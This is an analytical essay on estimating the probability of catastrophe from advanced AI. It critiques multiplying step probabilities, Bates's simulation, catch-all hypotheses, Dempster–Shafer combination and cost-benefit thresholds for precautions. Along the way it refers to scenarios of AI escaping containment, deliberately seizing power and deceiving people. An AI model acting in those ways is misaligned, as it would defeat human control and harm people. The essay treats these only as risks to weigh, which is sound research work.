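One problem with multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is that people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and two steps towards catastrophe each have a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step has a 50% chance overall, so someone who simply multiplies these gets 25%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, and the chance of the second rises to 82%. The correct answer is 50% × 82% = 41%.

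Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others, as a way to include such links. But experts then have to supply many more conditional probabilities, which they find difficult to calibrate well.

People may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from six steps, or 28% from twelve, however strong the evidence. Third, catastrophe might happen even if one of the steps doesn't. For example, a dangerous system could escape by accident even if nobody had found it attractive to use. Carlsmith accepts this, calls his figure a lower bound for catastrophes of this general kind, and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

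Carlsmith replies to the objection that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. He also rewrote the argument in three steps, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test, because he had already worked with the six steps and tried to keep his answers consistent.

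Nate Soares used the three-step version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought this was probably too low, because of the multiple stage fallacy and because catastrophe could happen in ways the steps don't cover. He and Carlsmith used the same three steps, so the number of steps can't explain the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. They disagree about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe and whether society would respond well.

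Soares also thinks the argument should list what humanity needs in order to survive, instead of what has to go wrong. The choice can change the estimate. If six things each have an 80% chance, the risk is 26% when catastrophe requires all six and 74% when survival requires all six. Someone with fully consistent beliefs would get the same risk from either list, so it is worth asking experts to work through both.

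Another check is to ask for the overall risk directly. Kokotajlo gave 65%, well above the 44% implied by his six answers. The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of their medians. These gaps fit the objection, but some people may have included catastrophes that skip a step, and a product of medians needn't match any individual's beliefs.

### Replacing single numbers with distributions

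In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk using a modified version of Carlsmith's steps. The questions assumed that people would build human-level AI, set no deadline and excluded deliberate misuse. The average answers to the six steps multiplied to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate of the whole risk was 23.2%. Multiplying may have lowered the result, but a gap of this size could also arise because some respondents were pessimistic about every step, as with Carlsmith's reviewers.

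Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, just over half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%. One very low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it, because no probability can exceed 100%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people had overestimated it by treating uncertain numbers as if they were exact.

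The simulation doesn't justify lowering the overall estimate to 1.6%. About 5% of the simulated results put the risk at 50% or more, and these alone contribute at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5 percentage points to the average. The simulation picked the answer to each step independently, so the average of the products should be close to the product of the average answers, or about 19%. Bates's headline figure is much lower because it is a geometric mean.

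The comparison with aliens also fails here, because the two models produce different kinds of result. A model of alien life estimates the number of civilisations, which can average billions even when there is a good chance that there are none, so the average is a poor guide to whether we are alone. Bates's simulated results are already probabilities of catastrophe. If each is equally likely to be correct, the overall probability is their ordinary average.

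Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. Picking each answer from a random respondent also separates views that people hold together. Pooling Bostrom's and Goertzel's views step by step does the same. A simple improvement would be to multiply each respondent's own six answers and publish the spread of the 42 products.

The survey is more useful for finding where people disagree. Fourteen respondents described themselves as at least marginally expert. On average, they gave a 76% chance that an AI already in a position to do great damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone, compared with 57% for the whole group. On each of the other five steps, the two averages differed by at most seven percentage points.

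## Allowing for positions nobody put forward

Baum and colleagues assumed that either Bostrom or Goertzel was right on each of the three questions in their model. They added that both could be wrong, and that accounting for other plausible positions could move their 25% estimate to "virtually any value" between 0 and 1. How far the estimate can move depends on how likely it is that the truth lies outside the known positions, and moderate doubt can't move it nearly that far.

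### How far the estimate can move

The catch-all is the hypothesis that the truth lies in none of the positions an analyst has considered. Let $m$ be the estimate from the known positions, $w$ the probability of the catch-all, and $q$ the risk of catastrophe if the catch-all is true. Then

$P = (1-w)\,m + wq$

Nobody knows $q$, but it can't be below 0 or above 1. So $P$ lies somewhere between $(1-w)m$ and $(1-w)m + w$. With $m$ at 25%:

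| Probability of the catch-all | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.75% | 28.75% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 92.5% |

The width of the range always equals $w$. The warning therefore holds in full only for someone nearly certain that every known position is wrong, and such a person has little reason to start from 25%.

These ranges are probably too wide, because their endpoints assume that the unknown positions all guarantee safety or all guarantee catastrophe. If the analyst puts $q$ between 5% and 60%, a catch-all of 20% gives a range of only 21% to 32%.

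Subtracting $m$ from both sides of the formula gives $P - m = w(q - m)$, so the catch-all raises the estimate only if the unknown positions are more dangerous, on average, than the known ones. For an estimate near the middle it could go either way. For an extreme one, it can go practically only one way. Suppose one expert says 0.01% and another 99.9%, and an analyst corrects both using a catch-all of 20% and a $q$ of 50%. The results are about 10% and 90%. The experts' odds differed by a factor of ten million, and the corrected odds differ by a factor of 80. (The analyst should first ask whether the experts had already allowed for unknown positions, since otherwise the correction may count the same doubt twice.)

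An analyst can also add a catch-all to each step of a model. If each of the three disputed steps in the 2017 model gets a catch-all of 20%, the overall risk lies between 13% and 36%. If the steps are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one has an answer nobody thought of. A single catch-all of 49% for the whole model would raise the top of the range to about 62%. The top is much lower with separate catch-alls because a surprise at one step leaves the other two in place. Some missing positions don't fit into the tree, such as many individually harmless systems together causing the damage, so the model as a whole also needs a catch-all for those.

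### Flaws in arguments for a very low risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied a closely related problem. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is really the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let $p$ be the reported figure, $f$ the chance that the argument is flawed, and $g$ the risk of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then

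$(1-f)\,p + fg$

This has the same form as the catch-all formula, with "the argument is flawed" in place of "the truth lies elsewhere". If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

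One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish between errors in theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth, putting it at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside.

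One of their cases concerns an actual risk of extinction. Before an American particle collider opened, physicists put the chance that it would create a form of matter that consumed the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk they had calculated. The safety case also relied on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had never destroyed the Earth. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed anything else, because nobody would have survived to observe it. When they corrected for this flaw, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year, so as far as anyone can tell, the collider was safe even though the argument was flawed.

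*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the courts. It quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, speaking of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. A judge can learn very little from such a number, because the chance of a mistake in the argument behind it is much larger.

Most estimates of the risk from superintelligence are far higher than this, and Ord and colleagues note that the correction hardly matters for moderately high estimates. The table assumes a 5% chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is.

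| Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament) | 0.86% |
| 5% (ESPAI's median) | 5.25% |
| 25% (the 2017 model) | 24.25% |

The lowest estimate rises by a factor of 51, while the others hardly change or roughly double. Anyone who gives a figure as low as 0.01% needs to be extremely sure of the argument for it, and no argument about superintelligence has been tested nearly as thoroughly as particle physics.

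An obvious objection is that the same reasoning would have us worry about dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils because nobody can describe a way for one to cause a catastrophe. People have described several ways superintelligence could cause one, so the reply doesn't work there.

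Independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments for safety each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is only 1%. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers: small black holes should evaporate, any that didn't would almost certainly behave the same way as those made by cosmic rays, and any that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Reassuring arguments about superintelligence tend to be less independent. "Developers will notice bad behaviour early" and "governments will step in after the first accidents" both depend on the trouble being visible before it is too late.

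### Setting the catch-all's probability

Long before anyone worried about AI, philosophers of science were worrying about theories nobody had thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill's observation that two conflicting theories sometimes fit all the known facts tolerably well, while there are "probably a thousand more which are equally possible" that our minds are unfitted to conceive. The physicist Pierre Duhem asked why light had to be either a stream of projectiles or a wave in a medium, and it turned out to be neither.

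In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford made this into an argument from history. According to Votsis's review, he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they accepted. Ruhmkorff specifies that such an alternative must be a scientifically serious rival that no scientist has thought of yet, and that the available evidence must support it at least as well as the best existing theory. Stanford concludes that we should withhold belief even from our best theories, since they probably have such alternatives too.

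His argument is stronger for superintelligence than for physics in one way, because the evidence is so limited that a great many positions are compatible with it. But it doesn't help estimate $q$. A position nobody has thought of, such as a new explanation of why AI systems deceive people, may imply much the same risk as the known ones. Parts of old theories also tend to survive in new ones. Only missing positions that would change the forecast matter for a risk estimate, so $w$ can reasonably be lower than the chance that the known positions are wrong in some respect.

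Many philosophers refuse to give the catch-all a number. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, follow Abner Shimony, who suggested this in 1970. One normally judges a theory's initial probability by comparing it with its rivals, but the catch-all has no content beyond "none of the above", so there is nothing to compare. It also makes no predictions, so nobody can calculate how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower its probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose either carrying $w$ through the calculation as an unknown or stating every result on the condition that the truth is among the known positions.

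The condition is easy to state, and more surveys and models should include it. The 2017 result would then read "25%, if the right answers are among Bostrom's and Goertzel's". But a government deciding what to do needs an estimate of the risk without the condition.

We can get a rough $w$ by asking people. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, model a person who knows that the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. They add a "none of the above" outcome and show that the person's choices between bets can reveal how likely they think it is. Suppose someone will win a prize if a panel decides in 2035 that none of ten listed positions describes how advanced AI systems have behaved. If they would swap that chance for a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize, but not for one with a lower chance, their $w$ for that question is 20%. Bets about extinction can't be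 settled this way, but the method makes people commit to a number on questions that will be resolved sooner.

Another source is the record of past questions on which experts disagreed. An analyst could count how often the answer lay outside everything they had considered. One example is the price of clean hydrogen in 2024, which was far above what either specialists or superforecasters predicted in the 2022 tournament. Some individuals may have predicted higher prices, so the count should use all the forecasts. The rate is probably at least as high for superintelligence as for ordinary technologies, because nobody has seen an example of superintelligence.

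Counting how many positions came up only once in a set of interviews doesn't give $w$, since a new position may well be false. For superintelligence, a $w$ of 1% or 90% seems hard to defend, but people could reasonably choose anything from 10% to 50%, so it makes more sense to publish results for several values than to argue for one.

A new position shouldn't necessarily lower $w$ either. Karni and Vierø point out that when explorers found new regions of the Earth, fewer were left to find, whereas the discovery of atoms or the structure of DNA made people realise how much more they didn't know. A new position on superintelligence could have either effect.

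### How a new position changes belief in the old ones

The simplest way to make room for a new position is to take its probability from the catch-all. If $w$ is 20% and the new position gets 8%, the catch-all falls to 12% and the old positions keep their probabilities. John Earman, another philosopher of science, calls this "shaving off". He worried that later theories would have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities, because each takes its share from what the earlier ones left. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem by never fixing the catch-all's probability, but an analyst who has published a $w$ can't do that, and may have to admit that it was too small.

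Someone who had no catch-all has to take a new position's probability from the old ones. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, assume a few conditions on how a consistent person would choose between options before and after a discovery, and prove that such a person reduces all the old probabilities in the same proportion. If A seemed twice as likely as B before, it still does. Their theory doesn't determine how much probability the new position should get.

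In the invented profession of 1,000 researchers, giving 20% to the fourth position, about many harmless systems competing, reduces the other three from 60%, 30% and 10% to 48%, 24% and 8%. This change raises the overall risk from 8.6% to 12.9%.

But keeping the old proportions isn't always reasonable. The most popular of the three positions was that developers would notice a badly behaved system and switch it off. If the danger can come from many systems that each behave well, there may be no badly behaved system to notice. The fourth position is therefore a reason to doubt that one more than the other two. If all 20 percentage points came from the most popular position, the risk would be 14.4%. If the new argument refuted that position completely and the other three kept their proportions, the risk would be about 24%. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the earlier theory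 to cover discoveries that rule out things people had thought possible.

A new position can also gain support from evidence that people already had. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a chance of one in 10 billion in a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 in a careless one, so carelessness looks over three million times as likely as care. But both explanations fit the results badly, so she thinks of a third, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she considers all three explanations equally likely before the tests, the same five results make contaminated strips 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen.

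The inspector's warning sign was that even her best explanation made the results very improbable. An analyst of superintelligence can look for the same sign by recording how probable each position made the events that later happened. When events surprise the supporters of every position, $w$ should go up, though the formula doesn't determine by how much. For example, the speed of AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone, which is a reason to suspect that something is missing from the usual views about pace, but a weaker reason to suspect the same of views about control.

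*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) criticises Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule for losing ordinary Bayesian learning's guarantee that, with enough evidence, a person's probabilities will converge on the truth if it is among their hypotheses. The paper offers a revised rule that keeps a version of the guarantee. Losing the guarantee is a defect for a science with a steady supply of data, but it matters less here because nobody will observe a long series of superintelligences.

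### Belief and plausibility

An analyst can report how much of the probability is unknown instead of choosing a value for $q$. Lohn (2026) recommends this to policymakers in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn argues that a single probability conflates randomness with ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance.

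Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence for a star on one side in six, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. These terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of reasoning about evidence that doesn't force people to divide all their confidence between "yes" and "no".

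For AI risk, each expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe ($C$), certainty that there won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$ and plausibility is $C + I$. Two experts who both say "25%" could then have very different views. One might mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), having thought the matter through and found the odds to be three to one against. The other might mean (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), having almost no evidence, with the little there is pointing three to one against.

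The catch-all fits into this scheme. With $m$ at 25% and $w$ at 20%, $C$ is 0.2, $N$ is 0.6 and ignorance is 0.2, so belief is 20% and plausibility is 40%, the same range as before. Lohn also suggests reducing the certainty of an expert the analyst considers unreliable. Treating someone as 30% reliable means multiplying $C$ and $N$ by 0.3 and counting the remaining 0.7 as ignorance, which is the same as a catch-all of 70%.

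Lohn divides $C$ by $C + N$ to get back to a probability. In the catch-all example this gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%, which is the same as $m$. Dividing this way means assuming that the unknown positions are exactly as dangerous as the known ones. Splitting the remaining 0.2 of ignorance evenly between $C$ and $N$ would give 30%.

Combining experts is harder. Suppose expert A gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and expert B gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Multiplying each of A's numbers by each of B's produces nine pieces:

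| | B: catastrophe (0.4) | B: no catastrophe (0.2) | B: unknown (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.1)** | Catastrophe, 0.04 | Conflict, 0.02 | Catastrophe, 0.04 |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.6)** | Conflict, 0.24 | No catastrophe, 0.12 | No catastrophe, 0.24 |
| **A: unknown (0.3)** | Catastrophe, 0.12 | No catastrophe, 0.06 | Unknown, 0.12 |

When one expert is certain and the other doesn't know, the certain expert's view is used. The totals are 0.20 for catastrophe, 0.42 against, 0.12 unknown and 0.26 in conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other totals by 0.74 so they sum to 1. Yager's rule adds the conflict to the unknown total. Both rules are meant for experts with independent evidence. For experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests applying logarithmic pooling, another name for geometric pooling, to all three numbers.

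| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A alone | 10% | 40% |
| Expert B alone | 40% | 80% |
| Dempster's rule | 27% | 43% |
| Yager's rule | 20% | 58% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 22% | 61% |

Plausibility depends heavily on the choice of rule, and Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results. If the analyst mistakes a second interview with A for one with an independent expert, the rule lowers the plausibility of catastrophe from 40% to 18%, even though there is no new evidence. Experts on superintelligence have read so many of the same papers that the rule would constantly count shared evidence more than once.

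When experts disagree strongly, Dempster's rule can produce an even stranger result, of a kind the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made famous. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will stay under control, another is 99% certain that it will deliberately seize power, and both give the remaining 1% to accidental extinction. Dempster's rule makes accidental extinction 100% certain, because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes, and that analysts have had far more practice with probabilities than with belief and plausibility.

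The most useful part of the brief needs none of this arithmetic. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics put the probability at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn points out that both groups could have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe and differed only in how much evidence they thought there was against it, but we don't know whether they did because nobody asked them.

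### When a range settles a decision

The main objection to ranges is that they can be too wide to guide action. With a catch-all of 50% and no limits on $q$, the range spans 50 percentage points, and more research on the known positions won't narrow it. An official who is told that the probability is between 12.5% and 62.5% may reasonably ask how to act on that.

That depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the risk of a catastrophe that would do damage worth $L$. On average it prevents more damage than it costs if the risk is above

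$t = \dfrac{c}{rL}$

Suppose the damage comes to $100 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output, and each precaution reduces the risk by a tenth.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth paying if the risk is above | With a range of 20–40% | With a range of 12.5–62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 2% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $3 trillion | 30% | Not settled | Not settled |
| $5 trillion | 50% | Not worth it | Not settled |

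For the cheapest precaution, even the very wide range is good enough. The catch-all would need a probability of more than 92% before the bottom of the range fell below 2%, so arguing about its exact value would be a waste of time. (For human extinction, $100 trillion is surely far too low, and a higher figure would bring all three thresholds down.)

Someone who starts from a low estimate is in the opposite situation. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the $200 billion precaution doesn't look worth the money, but a catch-all of only about 1.6% lifts the top of the range above 2%. The decision then depends on what the unknown positions might be like.

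When the threshold falls inside the range, the government still has to decide, and either choice implies a view about $q$. For the $3 trillion precaution and a catch-all of 20%, the break-even point is

$q^* = \dfrac{t - (1-w)m}{w} = \dfrac{0.30 - 0.20}{0.20} = 50\%$

Taking the precaution makes sense if and only if the unknown positions carry an average risk above 50%. A very cautious government might decide by the top of the range, which is the same as setting $q$ to 100%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that when a choice can't be avoided, since doing nothing is also a choice, rough and contested probabilities are all anyone has.

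Still, judging whether $q$ is above or below 50% is much easier than estimating it. Ord and colleagues took this approach to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They had no estimate of that risk, but they thought it would be overconfident to put it so low without a further argument.

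The calculation so far assumes that a precaution works equally well whichever position is true, which may overstate its value. A test designed to catch deceptive systems might not protect against a danger nobody has imagined. If the $3 trillion precaution has no effect under the unknown positions, $q$ drops out of the calculation and only the 20% from known positions counts. The precaution is then worth $2 trillion at most, so the government should decline it.

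Some precautions could backfire. Baum and colleagues discuss keeping an AI in strict isolation, which would make it easier to contain but might prevent it from learning human values from people. Bostrom has favoured isolating a single international project, while Goertzel thinks an AI that interacts with many people is less likely to go wrong. If isolation cut the chance that containment fails from 51% to 34%, but raised the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals from 55% to 80%, the overall risk in their model would still be about 25%. A government that is unsure which positions are missing has some reason to prefer measures that don't depend on any one of them, such as keeping the ability to pause development and paying people to look for dangers not yet on the list.
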